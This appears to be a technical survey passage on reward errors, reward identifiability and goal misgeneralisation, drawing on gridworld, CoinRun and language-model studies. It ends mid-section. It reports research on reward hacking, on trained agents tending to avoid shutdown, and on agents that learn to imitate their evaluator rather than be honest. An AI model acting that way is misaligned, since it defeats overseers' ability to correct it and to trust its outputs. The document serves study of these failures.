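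According to *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction*, the square root can't be improved in general either, unless the best action beats the others by some margin, called a decision gap. For example, if the best response always leads by 0.2, errors smaller than 0.1 never change which response scores highest.

### Errors that are harmless or helpful

All of these limits count every error as a potential loss. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, object that the effect of an error depends on the path training takes. They analyse policy gradient methods, which adjust a policy in small steps towards higher average reward. A policy of the kind they study gives each response a number, its logit, and a higher logit means a higher probability. In the simplest case, where changing one response's logit leaves the others alone, the logit of y changes at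 the rate

π(y) × (r̂(y) − V̂(π)).

A response therefore becomes more probable only if it scores above the policy's current average, and its probability rises slowly if it is rare. This leads to five types of error.

| Error in the proxy reward | Effect |
|---|---|
| A wrong score below the policy's initial average | Usually harmless, unless the response is the best one |
| A wrong score for a response the policy almost never gives | Harmless for a limited time |
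| A low score for a mediocre response that is more likely than the best one | Can speed up training |
| A mediocre score for a bad response that is more likely than the best one | Can slow training down |
| A score for a bad response that is higher than the best one's | Can lead to reward hacking |

Surprisingly, some reward errors can help training. In one simulation by Shang and colleagues, the best response has a true reward of 1, a mediocre one has 0.8, and the rest have −1. When they trained on the true reward, the policy first moved to the mediocre response because it was more common at the start. It then stalled there, since a policy that nearly always gives one response has almost no gradient. When they wrongly scored the mediocre response at −1, the policy went straight to the best one. They prove that the time saved can be arbitrarily long if the best response starts out rare enough.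 In the regret split, such errors help by reducing ε, the shortfall from imperfect training, which the coverage limits take as given.

They found a similar effect in a language model that had to satisfy two constraints in each answer, such as starting with a verb. If one constraint was much easier at the start, giving half a point for each could teach the model to satisfy only the easier one, while rewarding only answers that met both could teach it to satisfy both. Partial credit worked better in some cases. The theory has exceptions too. If the mediocre response closely resembles the best one, the policy may need the reward for the mediocre response to learn the best one.

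The claim that errors on rare responses are harmless holds only up to a certain training time, which reconciles it with the example of the invented quotations. For an error of 1 on 0.01 per cent of responses, the theorem guarantees that the policy stays within 0.01 of the one trained on the true reward for 0.53 units of time. This guarantee is cautious, because if the example has only two possible responses and no KL penalty, the overrated one takes about 10,000 units to reach half of the policy's output, or about 13 if it starts at 10 per cent. Rarity thus delays the failure, while the tilt formula describes where optimisation ends if it continues long enough.

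The theorems cover a single prompt, a simple class of policies and exact gradients. They give little information about how an error on one prompt affects the responses to another.

### Judging a reward model by its accuracy

Developers usually judge a reward model by its ranking accuracy, the share of comparisons in which it scores the preferred response higher. This measure has the same weakness as the MSE. Only 0.02 per cent of random pairs of responses from the original policy include an invented quotation, so a reward model that misranks only those pairs is 99.98 per cent accurate. Accuracy also falls when the model ranks two responses that both score below the policy's average in the wrong order, though this usually does no harm.

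Shang and colleagues propose a harm-aware accuracy, which doesn't count a misranking as an error if all of the rejected responses score below the policy's average. The same reward model can therefore have different accuracies for different policies. They trained four small language models against each of 13 reward models, using another reward model as a stand-in for the true reward. Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the improvement in true reward better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlation stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. Giving less weight to improbable responses didn't consistently help. Accuracy on a standard benchmark was a much worse predictor than accuracy on the training prompts.

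*R-Align* (2026) reports a clear case in which the benchmark accuracy of reward models failed to predict policy performance. Two reward models with comparable scores on three benchmarks were each used to train the same language model under the same conditions. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but one policy kept improving on general, scientific, coding and instruction-following tasks while the other's performance collapsed.

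A more direct check is to test the reward model on the responses the policy produces during training. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) did this with an answer key for all 25,600 responses in each run. The paper's reward is a judge's estimate of the probability that an answer is correct. These estimates were off by 0.074 on average, compared with 0.141 for a more conventional way of reading the same judge's output. The average reward never exceeded the policy's true accuracy.

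Without an answer key, a designer can have experts rate a random sample of the final policy's responses. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, then 1,000 accurate ratings measure how much r̂ overrates π̂ to within about 0.09 at 95 per cent confidence, however far the policy has moved from the original data. The ratings don't measure how much r̂ underrates π*, because the best policy may give responses that π̂ never produces.

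## Checking whether training can rule out the proxy

More ratings reduce a reward model's error on the kinds of responses that people have rated. But if the proxy and the intended reward favour the same behaviour in every training environment, no amount of data from those environments can distinguish them. A reward is identifiable from a set of environments if no other reward fits the behaviour there, ignoring differences between rewards that never affect behaviour. This depends on the environments and on which rewards the designer considers possible, so the designer can often check it before collecting any data.

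### Rewards that fit the same behaviour

Suppose the mouse earns w points for reaching the cheese and 1 − w points for reaching the corner, where w is between 0 and 1, and reaching either one ends the episode. The intended reward has w = 1 and the corner proxy has w = 0. When the cheese is in the corner, the mouse earns w + (1 − w) = 1 for getting there. The shortest path to the corner is therefore optimal for every w, so training on more mazes of this kind does not help determine w.

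Now put the cheese 3 moves away and the corner 5, with γ = 0.9. Going to the cheese is worth 0.9²w and going to the corner is worth 0.9⁴(1 − w). If an optimal mouse goes to the cheese, then

0.81w ≥ 0.6561(1 − w),

so w is at least about 0.45. This rules out the pure corner proxy, but not a mouse with w = 0.5, which goes to whichever is nearer.

If an optimal mouse goes to the cheese when the cheese is m moves further away than the corner, then w/(1 − w) ≥ 0.9⁻ᵐ. The table shows which values of w remain possible after the designer sees a mouse go to the cheese in each maze. The last column gives the most that an agent optimising one of the remaining rewards could lose in a new maze if the designer wants w = 1.

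| Maze | Remaining values of w | Largest possible loss |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | 0 to 1 | 1 |
| Cheese 3 moves away, corner 5 | 0.45 to 1 | 1 |
| Cheese 5 moves away, corner 5 | 0.50 to 1 | 1 |
| Cheese 15 moves away, corner 5 | 0.74 to 1 | 0.35 |
| Cheese 25 moves away, corner 5 | 0.89 to 1 | 0.12 |

The designer doesn't have to find w exactly. A mouse with w = 0.74 chooses the corner only if the cheese is at least 10 moves further away, and at that distance discounting cuts the value of the cheese to 0.35 or less. The maze in the last row makes the other four redundant.

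*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this for rewards that are weighted sums of features. In the mouse's case, the features are reaching the cheese and reaching the corner. If the two always coincide, every path scores the same on both, so shifting weight between them never changes which path is better. The theorem covers unlimited demonstrations, comparisons between paths, corrections and emergency stops. Demonstrations narrowed the candidate rewards most with only five queries, and comparisons did with unlimited queries, but no kind of feedback can reveal a difference between features that never occurs in the environment.

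They also describe two small gridworlds with the same features and intended reward. Every reward that fits optimal behaviour in the first also fits in the second, but some fit only in the second. A designer who collects feedback only in the second, less informative gridworld can therefore end up with a reward that fails in the first.

Some ambiguity is unavoidable but harmless. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call it representational. Doubling every reward, or adding the same constant in every state, leaves optimal behaviour unchanged in all the environments they consider. (Those environments never end. If eating the cheese ends the episode, a constant bonus per step gives the mouse a reason to delay.) They exclude a reward of zero everywhere, which fits any behaviour because it makes every policy optimal. The remaining ambiguity,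 called experimental, is between rewards that would lead to different behaviour in some environment the designer hasn't tried. Each optimal policy the designer observes adds linear inequalities like the one for w, and the remaining candidates are the rewards that satisfy all of them.

### Goals compatible with training

The same ambiguity arises when the designer knows the intended reward but not which goal the agent has learned. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) defines the training-compatible goal set as all reward functions under which the trained agent's action is the best one in each state it visited during training. In CoinRun, the set includes rewards for reaching the coin and rewards for reaching the end of the level.

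Training data contain no rewards from unvisited states, so Krakovna and Kramar shuffle the rewards of those states freely and count the result as another compatible goal. This works only if the agent can't reach those states during training, as in CoinRun, where the agent can't move the coin. If a training maze has a door that the agent could open but never does, a goal that puts a huge reward behind the door isn't compatible, because the agent's path would be a poor choice under that goal.

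They apply the shuffling to an agent that is in a new state and can either shut down or carry on. Suppose it could reach n other states and keep returning to any one of them, so that the rewards there add up. If a compatible goal makes shutting down optimal, the shutdown state must have a higher reward than each of those n states. Swapping its reward with that of any one of them produces another compatible goal, under which the agent does better by carrying on. Each goal that makes shutting down optimal therefore has n counterparts that don't, so at least n/(n + 1) of the compatible goals lead the agent to avoid shutdown, or 90 per cent if there are nine such states.

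To turn this share into a probability, they assume that training picks a goal uniformly at random from the set. They list this as a simplification, along with non-negative rewards, a high discount factor and a new state from which the agent can't return to any training state. The uniform choice is hard to defend, because most shuffled rewards are arbitrary lists of numbers, but Brown and Young found systematic patterns in the goals their agents learned. So the 90 per cent is better evidence of how little training has ruled out than of what a trained agent will do.

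Friedl and colleagues compare two objectives, U and Ũ, instead of counting a whole set. They use the term "goal-environment ambiguity" for the case described in the first section, where both objectives have the same optimal policies on every training distribution. They prove that training may then return an agent with the wrong objective. An agent that pursues Ũ everywhere is optimal for U throughout training because of the ambiguity, so a training method that may return any agent with this property may return this one. If Ũ also diverges substantially from U, meaning that on some other distribution every policy that is optimal for Ũ does very badly under U, the agent fails on that distribution.

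The proof uses only half of the definition, that every policy optimal for Ũ is also optimal for U, as in a non-distinguishing environment. A designer who checks only whether the two sets of optimal policies are identical could be falsely reassured. Suppose the cheese is in the corner in every training maze, and the designer then adds mazes in which walls seal off the cheese but leave the corner open. The added mazes are non-distinguishing, but the two sets differ in them, so the training environment is no longer ambiguous by the definition. The corner-seeking mouse is nevertheless optimal in all of training, so training may still return it.

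A more useful check is whether policies that are optimal for the proxy lose more intended reward in training than the tolerance allows.

Friedl and colleagues use the same argument to prove that an agent may learn to imitate its evaluator even if the evaluator makes no mistakes in training. Their theorem assumes indifference, so for all the developers know, the training algorithm could return either the honest agent or the imitator. Both give the answers that earn full reward, so the developers cannot tell them apart using feedback that depends only on behaviour.

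Friedl and colleagues' example of training that isn't indifferent is a run that continues until the agent reaches a capability threshold. That wouldn't help here, because the honest agent and the imitator both reach it. Feedback based on the agent's internal workings could in principle distinguish the two, and Friedl and colleagues suggest research on such feedback.

In one example, a human engineer labels pieces of code as correct or incorrect, and every label in training is right. The agent may learn to predict correctness or to predict the engineer's label, and the two differ only on code with bugs that the engineer would miss. To separate them, the developers could plant subtle bugs and label the code from their own records of those bugs. This would penalise an agent that predicts the engineer's label, but not one that predicts what the developers' records contain.

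### Reusing a reward under new dynamics

In inverse reinforcement learning, a program infers a reward from an expert's demonstrations. Researchers hope the reward will still be correct in an environment where copying the expert's actions would fail. Potential-based shaping makes this harder to achieve if the learned reward depends on the state and the action but not on the next state.

For example, suppose a house has a hall and a kitchen. In the hall, "left" leads to the kitchen and "right" leads back into the hall. The kitchen has a potential of 10 and the hall has a potential of 0, with γ = 0.9. Shaping adds 9 points for choosing "left" in the hall, and later penalties in the kitchen cancel those points exactly, so we can't tell from the expert's behaviour whether the 9 points belong in the reward. If the two doors are then swapped, an agent that chooses "left" stays in the hall and can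 collect 9 points on every step without incurring the penalties.

A common model of an imperfect expert adds a bonus for randomness to the expert's objective. The expert then picks better actions more often, but never with certainty. Under this model, complete knowledge of the expert's policy in one environment identifies a reward of this kind up to shaping. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that two experts with the same reward in sufficiently different environments identify it up to a constant. A designer can then train optimal policies in any other environment with that reward. The condition on the two environments is

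rank [E − γP₀, E − γP₁] = 2|S| − 1.

Here |S| is the number of states, P₀ and P₁ are the matrices of transition probabilities, and E is a matrix that copies each state's value to all of that state's actions. The columns of E − γP₀ span the shaping changes that can't be detected from behaviour in the first environment, and those of E − γP₁ do the same for the second. The rank reaches 2|S| − 1 only when no changes except constants are hidden in both.

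The rank condition isn't enough when the number of demonstrations is limited. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) gives an example with two states, one of which earns the agent a point for every step spent there. In one training environment the actions have no effect, and in the other a single action has a tiny effect. The rank condition holds however tiny that effect is. But the experts act almost at random in both environments, so the negative of the true reward explains their behaviour almost as well as the true reward does. In a third environment, an agent trained on the negative reward scores about 4.81 below the best possible score, on a scale where earning the point on every step is worth 10.

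Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour therefore replace the yes-or-no condition with an angle θ, which measures how close the two environments come to hiding the same change in reward, apart from constants. If both experts are within δ of optimal under the learned reward, the loss in any new environment is at most

δ/(c × sin²(θ/2)),

where c depends on the problem. Halving a small angle makes this limit about four times as large. In a gridworld with wind, they gave one expert a north wind and the other an east wind. Stronger winds increased the angle, and the learned reward then worked better under a south wind.

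The formula is more useful for choosing environments than for certifying a reward. With four actions, γ = 0.9, rewards up to 1 and a weight of 1 on the randomness bonus, their explicit version multiplies δ by more than 10¹⁵. They also prove that a reward learned from a single expert transfers approximately to environments with nearly the same transition probabilities.

In *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026) resolve the ambiguity by assumption and study the estimation error that remains. They fix the reward of an anchor in each state, such as giving a patient no treatment, which selects one reward from those that fit the demonstrations. The obvious method then estimates this reward in the source environment and uses it in the target environment. If the estimate doesn't quite satisfy the source's equations, the leftover error carries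 over directly into the target's values. Solving the equations for both environments together removes this error to first order, though errors in the estimated transition probabilities remain.

Both methods were tested in a simulator of sepsis treatment, with 2,500 episodes of expert demonstrations and 25,000 ordinary episodes from the target. Solving the equations together cut the mean squared error in the value of each state from 83.4 to 6.7. Regret fell only from 0.171 to 0.168, so most of the error in the values had little effect on the choice of treatment.

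Neither method can test the anchor. If giving no treatment is worse in some states than the designer assumed, the selected reward differs from the true one by a shaping term. This term has no effect in the source, so more demonstrations there won't reveal it, but it can change which treatment looks best in the target. Hao and colleagues say they don't aim to resolve all the ambiguity in the reward.

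### Choosing the next environment

A designer with several candidates left needs another environment that separates them. A few may be enough if the designer has full control over the environment. Suppose one button delivers the cheese with probability p and another takes the mouse to the corner with probability q. The mouse prefers the cheese button if w is above q/(p + q), so each choice shows whether w is above or below a threshold that the designer sets. Halving the remaining range each time locates w to within 0.001 after ten choices. Amin and Singh prove that a logarithmic number of environments is also enough in more general settings, if the designer can choose any transition probabilities on a fixed set of states and observe the agent's whole policy.

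Usually the designer can only choose environments from a fixed list. Amin and Singh show that a greedy rule, which always picks the environment expected to reveal the most, is then close to the best possible. Larian and colleagues apply such a rule by counting how many new inequalities each environment would add. They generated 50 gridworlds and held out 10 for testing. With demonstrations, the rule used about four environments on average, and the learned reward caused no regret in the held-out gridworlds. Spreading the same number of queries at random left substantially more regret. But their teacher computes the inequalities from the intended reward, so the experiment shows how few environments can be enough but doesn't show how a designer who can't write that reward down would find them.

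Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, drop that assumption. Their program first requests demonstrations in each available environment in turn to get a rough estimate of the reward. It then requests them wherever they should reveal most about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain. After n rounds with m demonstrations each, the loss in any new environment is at most of the order of

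d₁d₂/(nm) + gB²,

apart from logarithmic factors. Here d₂ is the number of independent directions in which the available environments can reveal the reward, and d₁ is a similar number adjusted for noise in the demonstrations. B limits the size of the reward's weights, and g measures how strongly behaviour in the new environment depends on directions that no available environment reveals.

Doubling the number of demonstrations halves d₁d₂/(nm) but leaves gB² unchanged. If the cheese is always in the corner, shifting weight from the corner to the cheese is one of the hidden directions, so the bound for a maze that separates the two stays above zero however many demonstrations the designer collects. The designer can reduce gB² only by adding a different kind of environment to the list.

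Villin and colleagues tested learned rewards in 1,000 new environments after 100 demonstrations. The table gives the worst loss.

| Where the demonstrations came from | Training environments equally different from one another | Training environments unevenly different |
|---|---|---|
| One environment | 0.182 | 0.244 |
| Each environment in turn | 0.032 | 0.196 |
| Environments chosen by the program | 0.029 | 0.126 |

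Having several environments mattered much more than choosing among them when all were equally different, but choosing helped when some were nearly redundant. In a set of 100 mazes, the program needed 20 demonstrations to match the result of 100 demonstrations taken from each maze in turn. These figures are for a version that skips the initial round of every environment, although the guarantee requires that round. The version that included it did slightly worse in the 1,000 new environments. All the experiments used small environments that the researchers could solve exactly, and the theory assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features.

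The program often chose mazes in which the expert couldn't reach any of the goals. An expert that wanders at random in such a maze shows that it values all the reachable squares equally. For the mouse, the designer could seal off the cheese and leave the corner open. A mouse with w = 1 would wander, while one with w = 0.95 would tend to head for the corner, so this maze can distinguish rewards that even the last maze in the first table doesn't. This works only if the expert acts randomly when all its options are equally good, because going to the corner is also optimal for a mouse with w = 1.

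The same maze is useless for training an agent to ignore the corner, because it is non-distinguishing. An environment penalises a candidate goal only if an agent that follows the goal loses intended reward there, and a larger loss is better. With the cheese 6 moves away and the corner 4, a mouse with w = 0.5 goes to the corner and loses 0.59. With the cheese 25 moves away and the corner 5, it loses only 0.08. The longer maze rules out more values of w when the designer infers a reward from optimal behaviour, but the shorter one makes it harder for this mouse to stay within the training tolerance.

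A designer can therefore compare the remaining candidates in pairs, treating one as the intended reward and the other as the agent's goal, and calculate the loss in each available environment and in those expected in deployment. A pair that causes little loss in deployment needs no further data. If a pair would cause a large loss in deployment but none in any available environment, more training in those environments can't help. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the agent can train in distinguishing environments once someone or something has found them, for instance in a simulator or a learned model of the world, but they don't assume that the designer knows the proxy in advance. They acknowledge that their approach may need different assumptions if every environment accessible before deployment is non-distinguishing.

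## Testing which goal an agent has learned

After training, a designer can use distinguishing environments again to find out which goal the agent acts on. A low intended return in these environments isn't enough to identify the goal. When the cheese is away from the corner, a mouse that walks to the corner and stays there scores zero, and so does a mouse that keeps running into walls. More navigation practice would help the mouse that runs into walls but not the one in the corner.

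### Three scores and a baseline

Abdel Sadek and colleagues separate these cases by giving each trained agent three scores. The intended return on non-distinguishing mazes shows whether the agent can do the task. The intended return and the proxy return on distinguishing mazes show how well it achieves each goal when the two conflict.

| Intended return, non-distinguishing | Intended return, distinguishing | Proxy return, distinguishing | Likely explanation |
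|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Low | The agent learned the intended goal |
| High | Low | High | The agent learned the proxy |
| High | Low | Low | The agent can't cope with the new mazes, or it follows a proxy that nobody listed |
| High | High | High | The agent pursues both goals, or the mazes don't force a choice |
| Low | Low | Low | The agent never learned the task |

The proxy return can reveal behaviour that barely affects the intended return. With a discount factor of 0.999, a detour of 20 moves through the corner lowers the return from the cheese by only 2 per cent, so a mouse that always visits the corner first would look almost perfect under the intended reward. In Keys and Chests, where a proxy reward is hard to define, Abdel Sadek and colleagues instead counted the keys the mouse was carrying. The distinguishing mazes have only three chests, so a mouse with more than three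 keys has collected some it can't use.

Judging whether a reward is high or low requires reference values. Marklund and colleagues point out that Langosco and colleagues formally define goal-directed behaviour but not what counts as low reward. Even a perfect mouse can't average 1 in the corner task, because walls seal off the cheese in some of the test mazes. The practical upper limit is the score of agents trained only on mazes from the distinguishing generator.

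The floor isn't zero either, because an agent can reach the goal by accident. In CoinRun the coin often lies on the way to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues therefore calculated how often an agent would hit a coin that it couldn't see. With both reference values, a designer can estimate how often the agent really pursues the coin:

share = (observed rate − accidental rate) / (rate for a coin-seeking agent − accidental rate)

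Suppose an agent that ignores the coin hits it in 40 per cent of levels and one that seeks it succeeds in 95 per cent. An agent that collects the coin in 51 per cent of levels has then covered only 11 of the 55 percentage points between them, a share of 0.2, even though 51 per cent looks like partial success. In the experiment, even agents that had only seen the coin at the end of the level missed it less often than expected of agents that ignore it, which suggests that they weren't entirely indifferent to it.

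### A definition that doesn't name the proxy

The three scores test one proxy at a time. The definition that Langosco and colleagues give covers many goals at once. A policy misgeneralises if it earns low reward in the new environment and its behaviour there looks more like the pursuit of some goal than like a fixed set of reactions. To make this precise, they calculate the probability of a trajectory τ, the sequence of states and actions, in two ways:

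p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) × η(R), summed over possible reward functions R

p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) × η(d), summed over possible devices d

A device is a policy that reacts to its observations without optimising anything, and η is the prior probability of each reward or device. The behaviour counts as goal-directed if p_agent is larger on average. The terms of the first sum also show which goals best explain the behaviour.

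They checked the definition in a 20-by-20 grid, where every accessible square was a possible goal. Under the definition, paths to the goal's old position were goal-directed with probability 0.9999, as were paths to its true position. The probability was 0.07 for a policy that had memorised one route and otherwise moved at random. The researchers constructed all these paths by hand, so the check shows that the definition sorts clear cases correctly, but not whether it works on trained agents.

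In larger environments the calculation quickly becomes intractable, and it is hard to say beforehand which goals are plausible. The definition by Friedl and colleagues likewise requires the agent to retain its capabilities while it pursues a new goal. The three scores approximate such definitions with little computation, but they work only for a proxy that the designer can name.

### The first demonstrations

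Langosco and colleagues were the first to demonstrate goal misgeneralisation in deep reinforcement learning. They modified games from Procgen, a collection that generates new levels automatically, and trained most agents on 100,000 levels. In CoinRun, one of these games, the layout varied widely between levels, but the coin was always at the right-hand end. The agent learned to handle varied obstacles, but going to the coin and going to the end of the level earned it the same reward.

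Placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of training levels made agents run past it much less often, and more randomisation reduced this behaviour further. The researchers measured lost capability separately, as the share of ordinary levels in which the agent died or got stuck.

"Go to the end" could still mean "keep moving right" or "go to the wall". To find out which, researchers let the agent pass through the wall at the end of the level. It kept moving right in all 114 cases where it reached the wall, so the true rate is at least 97 per cent at 95 per cent confidence.

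The training method has an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which predicts future reward and guides the actor's learning. The critic gave its highest value to positions just before the wall, and a visible coin did not discernibly change its predictions. The actor had learned to move right, while the critic had learned to assign high value to positions near the wall, so a designer who inferred the agent's goal from the critic would have identified the wrong proxy.

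In the maze task, the researchers let the cheese appear anywhere in a region around the upper right corner and varied the region's size from 1 to 16. Agents did better on fully randomised mazes as the region grew, but they kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large. A narrower proxy like this can survive when a designer moves the cheese only a short way. Abdel Sadek and colleagues did something similar in only some of their training mazes, confining the moved cheese to a block at the corner. Domain randomisation did badly for every block size they tried.

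Another maze agent was trained to reach a yellow diagonal line. When tested with a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem 89 per cent of the time (n = 102, leaving out cases where the red line blocked the way). This result is consistent with a true rate of about 82 to 94 per cent. Whether this is misgeneralisation depends on what the designer wanted. Training did not establish whether colour or shape mattered, so choosing the red line would have been wrong if the designer had wanted yellow things.

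Keys and Chests shows that an agent can learn a proxy that doesn't perfectly match the intended reward in training. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, and the test mazes had twice as many keys as chests. In the test mazes, the agent routinely collected every key before it opened the last chest, although half of the keys were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of its collected keys in the corner of the screen.

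### How many distinguishing environments training needs

The original experiments did not test shares of distinguishing mazes between 0 and 2 per cent. Abdel Sadek and colleagues varied the nominal share, α, from 0.00001 to 0.1, with 0 and 1 for comparison. They trained agents by domain randomisation and scored each agent on 256 mazes of each class.

| Task | Share at which agents stopped misgeneralising | Distinguishing mazes in a full run at that share |
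|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | About 10% | About 160,000 |
| Keys and Chests | About 10% | About 310,000 |
| Cheese on a Dish | About 1% | About 16,000 |

In the corner task, about 16,000 mazes with the cheese moved were therefore not enough when they made up only 1 per cent of training. The other scores suggest that the agents learned the wrong goal rather than lost ability. Agents did well on non-distinguishing mazes at every α from 0 to 0.1, and their proxy return on distinguishing mazes was high where their intended return was low. The only weak scores on non-distinguishing mazes came from Keys and Chests agents trained with α = 1, which had never seen a maze with few keys and many chests.

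According to the theorem by Abdel Sadek and colleagues, training that maximises average return may produce a proxy-following policy if α is at most the tolerance ε. The earlier estimate of the corner policy's loss in each distinguishing maze implies that the policy loses about 0.008 to 0.009 in average training return at a nominal α of 1 per cent, and ten times as much at 10 per cent. Agents that misgeneralise at 1 per cent but not at 10 per cent behave as if ε were between these two losses.

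But this means inferring ε from the result rather than using it to make a prediction. Nobody knows ε before a run, because it depends on the network, the algorithm and the length of training. Even if ε were known, it wouldn't be enough to predict the result, because the theorem shows only that misgeneralisation is possible. An agent that went to the cheese at α = 0.00001 wouldn't contradict the theorem.

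The theorem does not account for how the agent observes the maze, which affected the results in Cheese on a Dish. The agent sees the maze as a stack of layers, one for the walls, one for the mouse and so on. In the main experiments, six identical layers showed the dish and only one showed the cheese. Abdel Sadek and colleagues added the extra dish layers to get a clearer case of misgeneralisation. With a single dish layer, domain randomisation was fairly robust even at small α, and adding more made it much more likely to fail. The extra layers change neither the mazes nor the rewards, so for a given ε the theorem gives the same result for one dish layer as for six. The 1 per cent threshold therefore depends partly on the number of dish layers.

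Longer training lowers the threshold somewhat, as expected from the theorem if extra steps reduce ε. With α at 0.1 per cent, Cheese on a Dish agents gradually stopped misgeneralising after 200 million steps. At lower values of α, training for up to 1.5 billion steps brought diminishing returns.

None of these thresholds is a safe value of α for a new task. CoinRun agents improved greatly at 2 per cent, while mouse agents in the corner task needed about 10 per cent. If deployment draws only from the distinguishing generator, a designer can still get a guaranteed limit on average deployment regret by dividing average training regret by α, as described in the earlier section.

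### Why agents settle on a proxy

Langosco and colleagues propose two preconditions for goal misgeneralisation. Training must be varied enough for the agent to learn skills that work in new levels, or it will memorise sequences of moves and fail when the level changes. There must also be a proxy that correlates with the intended reward in training but diverges from it later. Almost any realistic task meets both conditions, so the outcome depends mostly on which goal is easier for the network to learn.

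They suggest two reasons a proxy can be easier to learn. It may use simpler features, or features that the network is already biased towards, such as a direction of movement instead of a small object. It may also be denser, meaning it rewards the agent more often. A mouse has to find a key before every chest it opens, so collecting keys gives it earlier and more frequent signs of progress.

*Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization*, a 2022 forum post, conjectures more generally that training is more likely to produce simple goals. A simple goal fixes fewer of a network's parameters, so many more parameter settings produce it. An agent would then be more likely to learn "go to the end of the level" than "pick up the coin and go to the end of the level". The post contains no experiments, and a commenter objects that the order in which an agent learns things may matter more. One of the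 post's examples fits both views. An agent rewarded for chopping trees first chopped every tree it could, and only later learned to leave enough standing for the forest to regrow.

The experiment with the dish layers is hard to explain by simplicity alone. "Go to the dish" is as simple a goal with six layers as with one, but the extra layers give the network a stronger signal to learn from, so how prominent a feature is to the network seems to matter too.

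### Predicting preferences from the training history

Brown and Young ran a large survey instead of guessing at particular proxies. They trained 298 agents to reach objects in eight-by-eight mazes. Some agents had one training stage with one goal, such as a red cross, and others had a second stage with a different goal. Some stages also included a distractor, an object that earned no reward. They then tested each agent in mazes containing two objects, covering all 276 pairs of 24 objects, and recorded which object the agent reached first in each of 100 episodes per pair.

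They first tested whether an agent's choices were consistent. They gave each object a score, and the difference between two scores set the odds of the agent choosing one object over the other. A consistent agent that prefers A to B by 3 to 1 and B to C by 3 to 1 should prefer A to C by 9 to 1. Scores fitted to three-quarters of an agent's pairings predicted which object it chose more often in 89.73 per cent of the remaining pairings, excluding near-ties. This figure measures consistency because the scores come from the agent's own choices, not from its training history.

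The agents' preferences clearly reflected their training history. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly preferred blue things and diamonds, although the second stage rewarded neither. Across the two-stage agents, features that appeared only in the first goal kept much of their value. Agents whose goals had included a wider range of features also pursued more kinds of object.

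Brown and Young developed a method, latent policy gradients, to predict such preferences before testing an agent. It simulates training using ten numbers instead of a network with 4.8 million parameters.

1. Describe each object by its colour and shape, using ten features in all (four colours and six shapes).
2. Represent an agent by ten hidden numbers, w. A table S, the saliency matrix, converts them into a value for each feature, and an object's value v is the sum for its colour and shape.
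3. Turn values into choices. With objects a and b in the maze, the agent reaches a with probability exp(v_a)/(exp(v_a) + exp(v_b) + 1), where the 1 stands for reaching neither.
4. Simulate each training stage by changing w in small steps that raise the probability of reaching the goal. A bonus for randomness, with weight τ, stops that probability from approaching 1. The next stage starts from the w that the previous one produced.
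5. Compare the predicted choices with the real ones, and adjust S, τ and the starting value of w to improve the match. All the agents share these 57 parameters.

With no distractor, a stage that runs to convergence raises the goal's value to exactly 1/τ. The fitted τ is 0.698, so the goal ends with a value of 1.43, and the simulated agent reaches it 81 per cent of the time when it is the only object. Because the steps change w, they also change the values of other objects, and S determines by how much. The fitted parameters give these values after convergence, where reaching neither object has a value of 0:

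| Object | Trained on a red cross only | Trained on a blue diamond, then a red cross |
|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 1.43 | 1.43 |
| Blue diamond | −1.80 | 1.17 |
| Blue cross | 0.57 | 2.21 |
| Red ring | −1.34 | −1.58 |

In a maze with a red cross and a blue diamond, the simulated agent trained only on the cross goes to the diamond 3 per cent of the time. An agent that also went through the earlier training stage does so 38 per cent of the time. Of the objects in the table, this second agent most often chooses the blue cross, which was never a goal in either stage but shares one feature with the goal of each.

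The method correctly predicted which object the agent preferred in 87.71 per cent of pairings across the whole dataset, or 79.03 per cent when the comparison ignores episodes in which the agent reached neither. The main measure of fit is the KL divergence between real and predicted choices, where lower is better. The method's divergence was 0.151, and 0.153 on training histories held out from the fit. Treating all outcomes as equally likely gives 0.368. Fitting scores separately to each agent's actual choices gives 0.092, which is the best any model of this type could do.

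A version that ignored all but the last stage did much worse, at 0.204, which is good evidence that earlier goals persist. The evidence that the order of stages matters is weaker. Reversing two goals that share a feature can clearly change what an agent values, but a version that ignored order did almost as well as the full method, at 0.153. When Brown and Young fitted the parameters only to one-stage agents, the method still predicted two-stage agents far better than guessing (0.185 against 0.378).

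All the agents used the same type of network and training algorithm, and they were trained in at most two stages, with one random seed per training history. The method assumes that an object's value is the sum of its features' values. A designer has to list those features in advance and train many agents to fit S. The corner proxy wouldn't appear in this version, because it depends on location and the method only covers colours and shapes.

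Even the preference for shape may not hold across tasks. Brown and Young's agents usually followed shape over colour, whereas the agent of Langosco and colleagues followed colour when it chose the yellow gem. The two studies used different networks, images and objects. Black was the weakest feature in the larger survey, probably because the walls were black too. How strongly a feature influences a network depends on how the task presents it, so a designer shouldn't assume that a ranking of features from one task will hold in another.

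### Tests on language models

In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) ran the closest equivalent of the moved-coin test for language models. They turned school mathematics problems into multiple-choice questions and trained ten models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, on questions where the correct answer was always option A. The models were rewarded only for correct answers, but solving the problem and always choosing A earned the same reward. They then tested the models with the options shuffled.

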